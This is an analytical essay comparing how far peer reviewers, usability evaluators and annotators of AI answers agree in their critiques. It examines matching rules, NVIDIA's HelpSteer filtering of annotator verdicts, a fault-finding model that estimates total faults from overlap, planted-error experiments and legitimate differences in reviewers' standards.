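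The subject and the venue are unlikely to explain this. The journals in Gusev's data cover many of the same sciences as the *Nature* papers, but their overlap is no higher than at the machine-learning conferences. An older study by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) supports this. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* used the same GPT-4 matching method for *Nature* journals and ICLR, and found that the average overlap between two human reviewers was about 29% for the *Nature* journals and 35% for ICLR. Both figures are closer to Kim and colleagues' coverage than to Gusev's.

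The matching rule is a more likely cause. When Gusev counted criticisms as the same if they shared a target, overlap at ICLR 2026 rose from 12.0% to 33.6%, much closer to the 43.8% that Kim and colleagues found for shared targets. The studies differ more on whether reviewers who pick the same target also make the same criticism. Coverage for shared criticisms is 59% of coverage for shared targets in the *Nature* data, but only 36% at ICLR. Gusev counted two complaints as the same only if one fix would answer both, which is stricter than asking whether they are the same criticism, and the model had to treat doubtful cases as different.

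There is another sign that the matching in the *Nature* study was generous. After correction, 6.0% of the pairs within a single reviewer's list counted as matches, a higher rate than between two reviewers. In a list of nine criticisms, about two pairs would be repeats. Some reviewers repeat themselves, especially in very long reviews, but it seems likely that GPT-5.4 also matched criticisms that were closely related but not the same. Gusev's procedure merges repetitions before it compares reviews.

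Splitting critiques into finer items can also lower the measured agreement. Suppose reviewer A writes in one bullet point that a survey had too few participants and that they were all students, while reviewer B objects only to the small number. A lenient judge will say that B covers all of A's bullet point if it counts as one item, but B covers only half if it counts as two.

Some of the threefold gap could also be measurement error, because the interval for the *Nature* pair rate, 0 to 7.7%, includes the 1.2% from ICLR.

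The right matching rule depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether annotators notice the same weak passage in an AI answer can count two critiques as matching if they target the same passage. If a second model will use the critique to repair the answer, the stricter rule is better, because two complaints about the same passage may call for opposite changes.

### What holds under every measure

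Fiske and Fogg found that two reviews typically share no critical point, but this result depends on the rule for matching points. The same result appears in Gusev's data. At ICLR in 2020–2022, two reviewers shared slightly less than half a criticism on average. Any pair that overlaps shares at least one criticism, so more than half of the pairs must have shared none. By Kim and colleagues' count, however, two *Nature* reviewers share about 2.3 items on average, and most pairs probably share at least one.

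In every study that gives a percentage, most of a reviewer's criticisms have no counterpart in a second review. The unmatched share is about 74% in the *Nature* data, about 91% at ICLR 2026, and well over half in the figures from Liang and colleagues. Even if criticisms count as matching whenever they share a target, another reviewer misses more than half of the items in the *Nature* data. A third review still adds many new criticisms at ICLR 2026, where it contained 7.2 on average and 6.1 of them were in neither of the first two reviews.

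Reviewers also agree more about where a problem lies than about what the problem is. When only the target has to match, coverage in the *Nature* data rises from 25.8% to 43.8%, and overlap at ICLR nearly triples.

When reviewers agree, they are responding to the particular paper. Criticisms from reviewers of the same ICLR paper overlapped about sixty times as much as criticisms from reviewers of different papers. Stock complaints that would fit almost any submission explain little of this agreement. When Gusev kept only criticisms that named something specific in the paper, such as a table or a dataset, overlap at ICLR 2026 was still 11.1%.

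Reviewers may agree more on important faults than on minor ones, but the evidence for this is indirect. Kim and colleagues compared human reviews with AI-written ones. A single AI reviewer raised 26.9% of all the points that human reviewers made, and 36.3% of those that scientists had judged correct, significant and well supported. The uncertainty intervals of the two figures overlap, and the study didn't include the same comparison between human reviewers.

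Critiques of AI answers are usually much shorter than peer reviews. Two annotators who each list three faults would share 0.8 faults on average at the coverage found in the *Nature* study, and about 0.25 at the coverage found for ICLR. At the ICLR level, roughly three-quarters of pairs or more would share no faults. The actual overlap could be higher if annotators with little space concentrate on the most serious faults, or if an AI answer has fewer faults to choose from than a scientific paper.

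## How far people who critique AI outputs agree

The best-documented assessors of AI answers are the annotators of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Their published agreement on overall verdicts is a kappa of 0.79 to 0.89, far higher than the reliability of a single journal or conference reviewer, which is roughly 0.2 to 0.35. Part of the gap is probably real, because a short answer is easier to judge than a scientific paper. A larger part exists because NVIDIA removed many of the annotations that disagreed with the rest.

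### How annotation differs from peer review

The most obvious difference between AI answers and long papers is length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements on 40,476 pairs of AI answers, which averaged about 1,700 characters, or perhaps 280 words. Two annotators can both read every sentence of a short answer, whereas reviewers of a long paper have to choose which parts to examine closely and may choose differently. A short answer also has fewer possible faults, so annotators are more likely to find the same ones.

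Annotators' critiques are also short, so they can leave out relevant points. In the HelpSteer3 data, a critique averages 438 characters, or about 70 words. In an NVIDIA preference dataset that let annotators explain their preferences at any length, explanations averaged 483 characters, and 68% contained a word related to correctness. In a later dataset that asked for one or two sentences, explanations averaged 215 characters, and 49% contained such a word. The share that mentioned length or detail fell from 47% to 31%. The two datasets contain different questions, but NVIDIA also attributes the drop to the shorter explanations.

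NVIDIA's guidelines are more specific than a typical review form. They define every point on the rating scale and rank the criteria, with correctness ahead of clarity and clarity ahead of length. They also require annotators to weigh mistakes by their effect rather than their number. In one example, an answer that names the wrong winner of a football tournament is worse than one that gets both the date and the city wrong. Some penalties are fixed, such as two points for answering a Chinese question in English and four for answering it in Japanese. Such rules address the problem that Pier and colleagues found among grant reviewers, who gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

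Guidelines also influence which faults people mention. NVIDIA told its coding annotators to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments. The annotators mentioned length or detail in their reasons in 38% of cases, compared with 31% for general questions, and NVIDIA attributes the difference to this instruction.

The effects of expertise and pay on agreement are harder to assess. Peer reviewers usually work unpaid in their own field. Wang and colleagues required relevant qualifications for the science and coding tasks in HelpSteer3, such as a degree or experience in software engineering, but their requirements for general questions were lower. Less expert annotators may all notice the easy faults and miss the difficult ones, which would raise agreement without improving the critiques.

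Pay can also give people a reason to ignore faults. NVIDIA hired a separate group to rewrite answers in line with the critiques, but some of these editors made their own changes instead. When researchers inspected these disagreements, the original critics were right much more often than the editors. The team attributes this to the extra work an editor faced after admitting a serious fault, whereas a critic lost nothing by reporting it.

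### How NVIDIA collected and filtered the verdicts

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in the most detail. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored AI answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Three people scored each answer, and two more scored it if the first three helpfulness scores were more than two points apart.

The team and its contractor, Scale AI, then clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases. For answers with more than three annotators, they kept only the three who agreed most. Scale AI had at least two people check each annotation, and it removed the work of annotators whom it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped answers whose remaining helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, which removed about 10% of the samples. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations.

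The team measured agreement with a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two scores. It behaves much like the ICC of a single annotator's scores, so the level of agreement can be roughly compared with that in peer review.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial scores | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
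| After the improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping disputed answers | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The often-quoted 0.706 for helpfulness comes from the middle stage, after the closest three had already been selected. Clearer guidelines and the removal of careless annotators may have produced real improvement, but the table can't separate this from the effect of selection.

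Annotators agreed no more on correctness than on helpfulness, although correctness sounds more objective. In the final data, the two scores correlate at 0.94, so annotators hardly distinguished between them. Kappa was low for coherence because nearly all answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so there was little variation to agree about.

A companion dataset shows how filtering alone can raise measured agreement. While scoring the answers, the annotators also said which answer in each pair they preferred, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report a kappa of 0.489 for these preferences before filtering. They then kept the three closest preferences for each pair and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. For example, if the preferences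 were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. With no further training of annotators and no changes to their preferences, this step raised kappa to 0.843, and dropping pairs with an average preference close to zero raised it to 0.878.

HelpSteer3 used much the same filter for its written critiques. Three to five people each wrote two to ten sentences on an answer, beginning with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The team kept the three critiques with the closest verdicts and dropped the answer if those were still too far apart, such as "slightly" and "perfectly" helpful. Early inspection had suggested that a lone dissenter was usually mistaken. That may be true on average, but the filter also removes critiques from dissenters who noticed an error the others missed.

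*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.890 after filtering and gives no unfiltered figure. The paper compares this with 0.878 for the earlier dataset, but that figure excludes near-ties and the new one appears to include them. If so, the fairer comparison is with the earlier dataset's 0.843, which includes them. The improvement may reflect better annotators or the stronger preferences they expressed, because a wider spread of scores tends to raise kappa. The multilingual annotators chose "slightly better" more often, and their kappa was the lowest of the four groups, at 0.857.

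### Why keeping the closest three raises agreement

In an invented example of the filter, five people score each of four answers from 1 to 5, and a developer keeps the three closest scores.

| Answer | All five scores | The three closest |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Second | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Third | 2, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Fourth | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |

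With all five scores, the ICC for a single annotator is 0.24, about the level of peer review. Keeping only the closest three raises it to 0.93, although the annotators and their judgements haven't changed. One annotator's score for a new answer would still have a reliability of 0.24.

The filter also changes the verdicts. The second answer's average rises from 2.4 to 3.3 because the filter removes both scores of 1. From the scores alone, we can't tell whether the two annotators who gave them were careless or noticed a serious error that the others missed, such as a dangerous dose of a medicine.

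With only two possible verdicts, the filter can produce perfect agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five annotators each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three must choose the same one, so a developer who keeps three matching verdicts will always see perfect agreement.

NVIDIA's filter had a weaker effect than this because most answers had only three annotators. The average in HelpSteer2 was 3.41, which suggests that about one answer in five went to five people. For the rest, the main filter was the rule against wide disagreement, and that rule alone keeps kappa high. If every pair of answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference* had the largest disagreement the rule allows, kappa would still be about 0.6 to 0.7, by a rough calculation from the published spread of preferences. The reported 0.89 is therefore only about 0.2 to 0.3 above the minimum.

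The published kappa describes agreement on the labels that remained after filtering, not how well two newly hired annotators would agree. This doesn't make the filtered data bad for training.

### Agreement before filtering

The initial figures of 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.489 for preferences are the better comparison with peer review. They are higher than the reliability of about 0.3 for one conference reviewer, but much closer to that than to 0.89. The answers also came from models of very different sizes, and a wide range of quality raises agreement. It is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from easier material and how much from better guidelines.

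Other projects show how much agreement depends on the task. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tests small AI evaluators against nine people who scored 300 AI answers. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967 and was 0.939 for the least similar pair. The paper also gives an ICC of 0.996 for the average of all nine scores, which corresponds to about 0.965 for one annotator, still far above anything in peer review. Agreement this close is likely only if the answers differ very clearly in quality, if the scoring rules leave little to judgement, or if the annotators influence one another.

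Critics agree far less about fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of AI-written stories and often disagreed about which was better, with all seven choosing the same story in only three pairs. Their written reasons suggest that they valued different things. Some looked at whether a character's actions revealed a state of mind, and others at how strongly the story made them feel a loss. In one pair, all seven agreed on which story showed more empathy but split five to two on which was better overall, presumably because they gave empathy different weight.

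### Whether annotators name the same faults

The kappa values from the HelpSteer datasets all measure agreement on verdicts. There is much less evidence about whether critics agree on the reasons for them. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues observe that people may suggest different improvements even when their ratings are similar, and give this as a reason for using three critiques per answer.

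They also print three critiques of an answer about "tourism marriage", which the AI system took to mean destination weddings. Two annotators called the answer mostly helpful and one called it perfectly helpful. The verdicts are close enough to pass the filter, but only one annotator named a specific fault, a bullet point about "unique experiences" that they found too generic to include. The other two critiques contain no complaint that could match it. One example can't show how common this is, but it illustrates a difference from peer review, where a critique without any criticism is rare.

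The closest thing to a measurement of agreement is a by-product of another NVIDIA project. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turned the HelpSteer3 critiques into yes-or-no labels for training. A language model listed the qualities each critique mentioned, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". This produced about 1.2 million labels, or roughly five per critique. Three volunteers checked 126 of the labels, and a majority judged 88.9% of them faithful to the critique.

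The team then kept a label only if both other annotators of the same answer had mentioned a similar quality. A second model measured similarity from the wording, with a threshold chosen so that synonyms such as "correctness" and "accuracy" would usually match. Earlier steps had removed about a fifth of the original 1.2 million labels. This step kept about 100,000, roughly one in ten of the rest.

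A label that matches both other critiques also matches each one separately, so if one label in ten matches both, coverage between two annotators must be at least 10%. If matches with the second and third annotators were independent, coverage would be about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. But a common topic such as accuracy is likely to match both critiques and an unusual one neither, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 32%.

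The published averages also imply that only about a third of the answers kept any label. For the other two thirds, the three critiques shared no quality that passed the test, even though NVIDIA had already selected them for similar verdicts.

This estimate of agreement could be too low or too high. The team set a strict threshold, expecting to lose some genuine matches, which makes agreement look too low. But the labels are broad topics rather than individual faults, which makes it look too high, since two annotators who both write about accuracy may have objected to different claims. Nearly two thirds of the labels are also praise, and many annotators may praise clarity without having noticed the same thing. The figures therefore don't show whether annotators name the same faults more or less often than peer reviewers. They do suggest that annotators can agree closely on verdicts and still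 have quite different reasons.

Existing data could provide better measurements of agreement. NVIDIA's annotators ticked boxes for particular types of fault, including "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing", and the usual agreement measures would work for a fixed list like this. NVIDIA did not release these ticks with the preferences, but the *RLBFF* team obtained some of them and built a test of 487 comparisons from cases in which all three annotators agreed. The test can't be used to calculate how often annotators disagreed, because the team also discarded pairs in which both answers had the fault or neither did.

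The written reasons are public. According to NVIDIA, each preference sample includes up to three annotators' individual judgements, each with a short reason. Researchers could split the reasons into separate points and match them across annotators, as Gusev did with peer reviews. In the Alibaba study, Wang and colleagues counted a model's critique as flawed if it was too unlike the human one. Applying that test to two human critiques of the same answer would show how often a competent annotator fails it.

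Critics' judgments are easier to compare on translation and computer code than on general conversation. An annotator can mark the exact words that a translation gets wrong, and two people's marks are easier to compare than two paragraphs of prose. A researcher can also insert a known bug into a program and record who finds it, which measures detection as well as agreement. The HelpSteer3 critiques of coding answers are longer than average, at 519 characters, which NVIDIA attributes to annotators being able to point to concrete problems in the code. Agreement on verdicts was still about the same for code (kappa of 0.897 after filtering) as for general questions (0.896).

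### Which peer-review findings probably carry over

Critics can reach similar verdicts for different reasons, and this is the peer review finding most likely to apply to critiques of AI outputs. It holds in peer review under every matching rule, and the *RLBFF* labels suggest the same pattern among annotators with similar verdicts. A high kappa on helpfulness therefore doesn't show that the critiques are interchangeable.

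On everyday questions, annotators probably agree on verdicts more than peer reviewers do. Based on the HelpSteer data, a reasonable estimate of reliability for one unfiltered annotator is around 0.5. Reliability should be higher when answers differ greatly in quality or the guidelines decide most cases, and lower for fiction or for pairs of equally good answers. As AI systems improve and make fewer obvious mistakes, agreement may fall even if annotators work just as carefully.

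Critics should also find a larger share of the faults when a short answer has one conspicuous error, such as a wrong date or a program that doesn't run. There is less reason to expect them to do better than peer reviewers on advice, essays and other open-ended answers, because people can object to what the answer leaves out as well as to what it contains.

Annotators may agree as little on which answers to flag for rare dangers as the NeurIPS committees did on ethical concerns. Filtering by agreement would then be especially risky, because when only one annotator in five notices a danger, the three who agree most closely will always be people who missed it.

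## Why two competent readers write different critiques

Competent readers write different critiques of the same work because they find only some of the faults, make some criticisms that are wrong, give the same fault different weight, and hold different but legitimate standards. A critic who finds an item in a colleague's critique that is missing from their own might think, for each of these reasons in turn, "I overlooked that", "that isn't true", "true, but too minor to mention" or "that only matters if you want something different from this work than I do".

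All four sources leave an item on one list and not on the other, so researchers can't tell from the lists alone which source caused a difference. They can partly separate the sources by planting a known number of faults, or by asking several experts to judge the same criticism.

### A model of fault-finding

The simplest model assumes that a piece of work has N faults and that every reader has the same chance p of finding each one, independently of the others. On average, a reader's list then has

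n = N × p

items. Two readers both find a given fault with chance p × p, so their lists share

m = N × p²

items. Dividing the second equation by the first gives p = m / n, and therefore

N = n² / m

The lengths of two readers' lists and the number of faults they have in common give an estimate of the total number of faults, which nobody can count directly. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

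Suppose two annotators each name three faults in an AI answer. If such lists share 1.5 faults on average, the model implies that the answer has six faults and each annotator finds half of them. If they share only 0.3, it implies 30 faults, and each annotator finds a tenth. Each list has three faults in both cases, so its length alone doesn't show how many the annotator missed.

In Gusev's data for ICLR 2026, the average review contains 7.2 criticisms and two reviews of the same paper share 0.61. This gives

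N = 7.2² / 0.61 = 85

p = 0.61 / 7.2 = 0.085

On these figures, a typical paper has about 85 faults and each reviewer finds about 8% of them. Two reviewers would therefore write very different critiques even if they made no mistakes and agreed completely on what counts as a fault.

The model also predicts that three reviews together contain N × (1 − (1 − p)³) = 19.8 different criticisms, and Gusev counted 19.92. This match is weak evidence for the model, because the inputs nearly guarantee it. Three lists of 7.2 items contain 21.6 items. Each pair of reviewers shares 0.61 items, and subtracting the overlap for all three pairs leaves 19.77. This subtraction completely removes any item that all three reviewers raised, so each of those must be added back once. There can't be more than 0.61 of them, so any model with the same two inputs must predict between 19.8 and 20.4.

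The difference between 19.92 and 19.77 is a better test of the model. It implies that all three reviewers shared about 0.15 criticisms, while the model predicts 0.05. A criticism from one review had about an 8% chance of appearing in a second, but a criticism that two reviews shared had roughly a 24% chance of appearing in a third. Apparently, some faults are easier to find than others, or some papers have more obvious faults. The program that matched the criticisms may also have grouped too many together in some papers.

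### Why 85 is not a count of real faults

The estimate assumes that every criticism is valid, that the matching is correct and that all faults are equally visible, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

Wrong criticisms make the lists longer without pointing to real faults. If 15% of the items at ICLR were wrong and no other reviewer repeated them, each list would have 6.1 valid items and the estimate would fall to 61. If several reviewers made the same wrong criticism, it would count as a fault.

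Missed matches make m too small and N too large, while false matches do the opposite. In Gusev's check against three other models, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Correcting for both raises m to 0.65 and lowers N to 80. The definition of a match affects N far more. Kim and colleagues matched criticisms more generously in the *Nature* reviews, where the average list had 8.8 items and coverage was 25.8%. With those figures, the same formula gives an N of only 34 faults per paper.

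Differences in the visibility of faults have the opposite effect from wrong criticisms. Reviewers tend to find the same conspicuous faults, which raises m and makes the estimated total too low. Suppose a paper has five faults that are each found by 30% of reviewers and about 200 that are each found by fewer than 3%. This would reproduce all the ICLR averages, including the number of criticisms that three reviewers share, but the formula would still estimate only 85 faults.

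| Assumption about ICLR 2026 | Faults per paper | Share that one reviewer raises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid items, correct matches, equal visibility | 85 | 8.5% |
| 15% of items wrong and never repeated | 61 | 10% |
| Matching errors corrected | 80 | 9% |
| Five conspicuous faults, about 200 obscure ones | about 210 | 3.5% |

The number of faults is therefore very uncertain, but in every version a single reviewer raises only a small share of them. Liu and colleagues' estimate of 6% for NeurIPS is in the same range.

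The chance p also depends on what a reviewer chooses to include. A reviewer may notice a fault but leave it out because it seems trivial or the critique is already long enough.

### Errors that experimenters planted

When researchers plant errors in a paper, they know how many faults there are to find. *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) describes an experiment in which researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. It made no difference whether reviewers knew who the authors were or had to sign their reports.

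In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They sent everyone the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

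These experiments show that two reviewers' critiques can overlap little just because each reviewer misses errors. If each reviewer independently finds 29% of the errors, the second will raise only 29% of those the first found. This calculation doesn't involve wrong criticisms or differing standards, because the experimenters decided in advance what the errors were. Real overlap would be somewhat higher, since some errors were easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments.

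Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the other reviewers. Over 60% of them mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. This suggests that the lists weren't short mainly because reviewers found one fatal flaw and saw no point in writing down the other errors they had noticed. If that were the main reason, those who recommended rejection should have reported fewer errors.

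Reviewers also seem to differ in how much they find. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, gives the standard deviation for the first *BMJ* paper as 1.9 errors. It would have been about 1.4 if all reviewers had been equally likely to find each error. Neither face-to-face training nor a self-study package helped much. A Cochrane review of ten studies similarly concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

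The detection rate of about 30% is much higher than the 8% from the ICLR model, probably because these were major errors. The ICLR criticisms include many small ones that a second reviewer could easily miss. An annotator reading a short AI answer should catch plain errors, such as a wrong date, at a higher rate than either of these. When finding the error takes expertise or a check against an outside source, the annotator may do about as well as the reviewers of medical papers.

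### The evaluator effect in usability testing

Software designers have found the same kind of disagreement in usability tests, where evaluators watch people try out a product and look for the features that cause users trouble. Evaluators who watch the same test report different problems. Researchers call this the *evaluator effect*.

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped sessions and together found 93 problems. All four found 20% of these, while 46% appeared on only one list. If the problems had been equally easy to find, the figures would have been about 7% and 27%, so there were more very obvious and very obscure problems than that assumption predicts. Severe problems were easier to find. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), by the same team, reports that all four evaluators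 found 41% of them, while 22% appeared on only one list.

Each evaluator then chose the ten most severe problems from the combined list of 93. Eleven problems were chosen by more than one evaluator, and four of these had originally been found by only one or two evaluators. Some evaluators had probably missed a problem that they considered severe once they saw it on the list.

*The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found the effect among both novice and experienced evaluators, for both cosmetic and severe problems, and in both simple and complex systems. Its size varies greatly, with agreement between evaluators ranging from 5% to 65% according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*.

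Part of this variation may come from how reported problems are matched. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then decide, alone and in teams, which of the reported problems were the same. Ten experts also matched the problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and the evaluator effect was about the same size whoever did the matching. But individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same, and Hornbæk and Frøkjær doubt that a single correct matching exists.

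An average overlap can therefore be fairly stable even if many of the individual matches are open to dispute. This is reassuring for researchers who study thousands of reviews, but less so for a developer whose program decides whether a single criticism by a model matches the reference critique.

### Criticisms that are wrong

Some criticisms appear in only one critique because they are mistaken. The scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues judged 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, and 79.1% of those from the worst. The same scientists had chosen the best and worst reviewers, which probably exaggerates the gap. They also had to mark a criticism as incorrect if its main point was unclear, so some of the rejected criticisms may have been badly worded rather than false.

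Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, checked human reviews for defects sentence by sentence. Their ReviewCritique dataset contains 380 reviews of 100 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Two experts independently examined the reviews of each paper, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. They marked 6.3% of the sentences as deficient, and 72% of the reviews had at least one.

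A sentence counted as deficient if it was wrong, but also if it was offensive, gave no constructive feedback or criticised the paper without evidence. The three most common problems, however, were misunderstanding the paper, overlooking something it already contained, and making a statement that showed a lack of expertise. Together they accounted for 61% of the deficient sentences, or about one sentence per review.

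A critic who reads only part of a text can make wrong criticisms as well as miss real flaws. A reviewer who skips a paper's appendix may miss an error in it and also complain that the paper lacks an experiment the appendix describes. The same can happen when an annotator skims the middle of a long AI answer.

A reviewer's verdict may also influence their criticisms. Reviews of rejected papers had more deficient sentences than reviews of accepted ones (7.4% compared with 5.3%). Du and colleagues suggest that reviewers who intend to reject a paper collect extra weaknesses to justify the decision. If so, annotators who choose a score before explaining it could do the same.

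Wrong criticisms are too rare to explain most of the difference between critiques. If 15% of the ICLR criticisms were wrong, removing them all would raise coverage only from about 8.5% to 10%. A criticism is also not likely to be wrong just because nobody else made it. When Kim and colleagues checked this for AI reviewers, scientists judged 81.8% of the AI criticisms without a human counterpart to be correct, compared with 84.4% of those with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Human reviewers may differ from AI reviewers here, but the result is a reason to be cautious about discarding a criticism because only one annotator made it.

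### Whether experts agree that a criticism is right

Kim and colleagues had a second scientist judge the criticisms of 27 papers. Both scientists read the same criticisms, so neither could overlook one, and any disagreement had to come from judgement.

| Question | Items judged | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
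| How important is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence for it? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The study that found 85.8% agreement on correctness found only 25.8% coverage. Experts usually accept a criticism when they see it, but most criticisms don't occur to a second reviewer or don't seem worth writing down, so much of the difference between two critiques isn't disagreement.

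The scientists agreed much less on which criticisms were wrong, which is why kappa is only 0.28.

*CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) reports even lower agreement. In a pilot study, five AI researchers read five reviews of rejected NeurIPS papers and rated how well-founded each criticism was on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was either 0.13 or 0.18; the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which figure is for this rating and which is for how subjective the criticisms were. Five reviews are too few for a precise estimate, but like the kappa of 0.28, the result suggests that experts often disagree about whether a questionable criticism is valid.

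The same annotators agreed better on what some of the criticisms were about. Alpha was 0.78 for whether a criticism concerned novelty and 0.45 for whether it concerned insufficient evidence. For clarity it was zero, partly because reviewers often write that something is "unclear" when they mean it isn't new. When the annotators picked the claim each criticism disputed, their choices matched only modestly, scoring 28.5 out of 100 for exact matches, even though they could choose from a prepared list. If experts can't agree on what a criticism is aimed at, two critiques can seem to differ merely because their wording is vague.

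### The same fault with different weight

The scientists agreed on importance 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for correctness. They rated a criticism's importance only if they considered it correct, and they could call it significant, marginally significant or not significant. Agreement by chance is less likely with three options, so the gap between the percentages exaggerates the difference. By kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the scientists agreed about equally well on both questions.

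Experts disagree about a criticism's importance much more often than about its correctness. A second expert gave a different answer about correctness for one criticism in seven, and about importance for two in five. Both experts considered the criticism correct and gave it the same importance in only about half of the 908 cases.

These differences also affect what people write down. The instructions defined "not significant" as a minor point better removed from the review. The published counts imply that at least one of the two scientists gave this rating to about a fifth of the criticisms that both considered correct. A reviewer who shares that opinion would leave the point out, and the omission would look like an oversight.

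The four usability evaluators also disagreed about which problems were most important. No problem was on all four of their top-ten lists. This is a demanding test of agreement, since evaluators with similar opinions can differ about which problem comes tenth, but the lack of even one problem common to all four is still notable.

Critics who list the same faults can also reach different verdicts because they weigh those faults differently, which may partly explain why the NIH reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

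### Different standards that are all legitimate

Most research on reviewer agreement treats disagreement as measurement error. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), the philosopher Carole Lee objected that this assumes each paper has a single underlying quality, which reviewers measure more or less accurately. On that assumption, peer review looks very unreliable by the standards of psychological testing. Lee cites a reliability above 0.9 for intelligence tests, about 0.6 for essay marking and about 0.2 for the Rorschach inkblot test, and the figures for peer review are close to the Rorschach's. But if quality has several dimensions, competent reviewers can disagree without either making a mistake.

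One reason Lee gives for disagreement between competent reviewers is that editors often choose people with different expertise, such as a statistician and a specialist in the paper's subject. If the statistics are weak and the theory is strong, the two should give different verdicts, but they aren't really contradicting each other because they assessed different parts of the work.

Reviewers can also agree on a criterion and apply it differently. Lee draws on Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who observed that two scientists may both value accuracy and still disagree about which theory is more accurate, because they care about different phenomena. Similarly, two reviewers who both want novelty may disagree about whether a paper is novel. In medicine, novelty often means that a new treatment outperforms the old one, while social scientists tend to look for an effect that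 nobody has reported before. Lee argues that similar differences can exist within a single field.

If this is right, reviewers should disagree even when they rate one criterion at a time, and they should comment on different aspects of a paper. Lee finds evidence of both. The reliability of a single reviewer's ratings was between 0.12 and 0.28 for criteria such as originality, importance and research design, and Fiske and Fogg found that reviewers rarely made the same criticisms.

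But both findings would also occur if reviewers overlooked things. In the fault-finding model, readers with identical standards still produce lists with little in common. Ratings of research methods were also about as unreliable as ratings of originality, where one might expect legitimate standards to differ more. Lee leaves open how much disagreement is reasonable. Even reasonable disagreement can make a decision arbitrary, because the outcome depends on which reviewers happen to get the paper.

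### What reviewers' characteristics explain

If standards depend on a reviewer's background, differences in background might predict disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, tested several such differences with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders, of which 89,284 were suitable for the main analysis. They measured disagreement by how far each review's score was from the application's average. The mean distance was 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

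The measured characteristics of reviewers made little difference to how much they disagreed. Single-gender groups disagreed about 2% less than evenly mixed groups. Groups with more varied ages disagreed slightly more, and the share of young reviewers had no clear effect. Stable differences between individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Adjusting the scores for each reviewer's general strictness reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. The 2014 NeurIPS data support this, since reviewers' opinions of particular papers varied about five times as much as their general leniency.

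Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than others, which was the largest effect for any reviewer characteristic and the opposite of what the team had predicted. This fits Lee's argument, because specialists may know of more issues on which informed people differ. Another possible explanation, which the study can't rule out, is that funders send specialists the most complex applications. Either way, a developer who hires more expert annotators shouldn't expect them to agree more.

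Hesselberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the applications, which accounted for 24.1% of the variation in how far scores fell from each application's average. At least part of this figure comes from how they measured disagreement. If only two people review an application, their scores are always equally far from the average, so all of the variation appears to come from the application. Even if three reviewers' scores differed only at random, their distances from the average would correlate at about 0.2.

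The study left 55.2% of the variation unexplained. That share includes any standards that affect a reviewer's opinion of one application but not of others, along with oversights, misreadings and changes of mood. The study therefore doesn't refute Lee. It didn't measure which theories or methods the reviewers favoured, and the paper notes that its measure can't distinguish justified from unjustified disagreement. Asking the same reviewers to score the same applications again months later would help separate standards from passing moods, because only the standards should persist.

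Developers have more control over standards than journals do, because they can tell annotators what to value. NVIDIA's rule that correctness comes before clarity prevents some disagreements, but two annotators who follow it faithfully can still disagree about whether an answer that leaves out an important exception is incorrect or merely incomplete.

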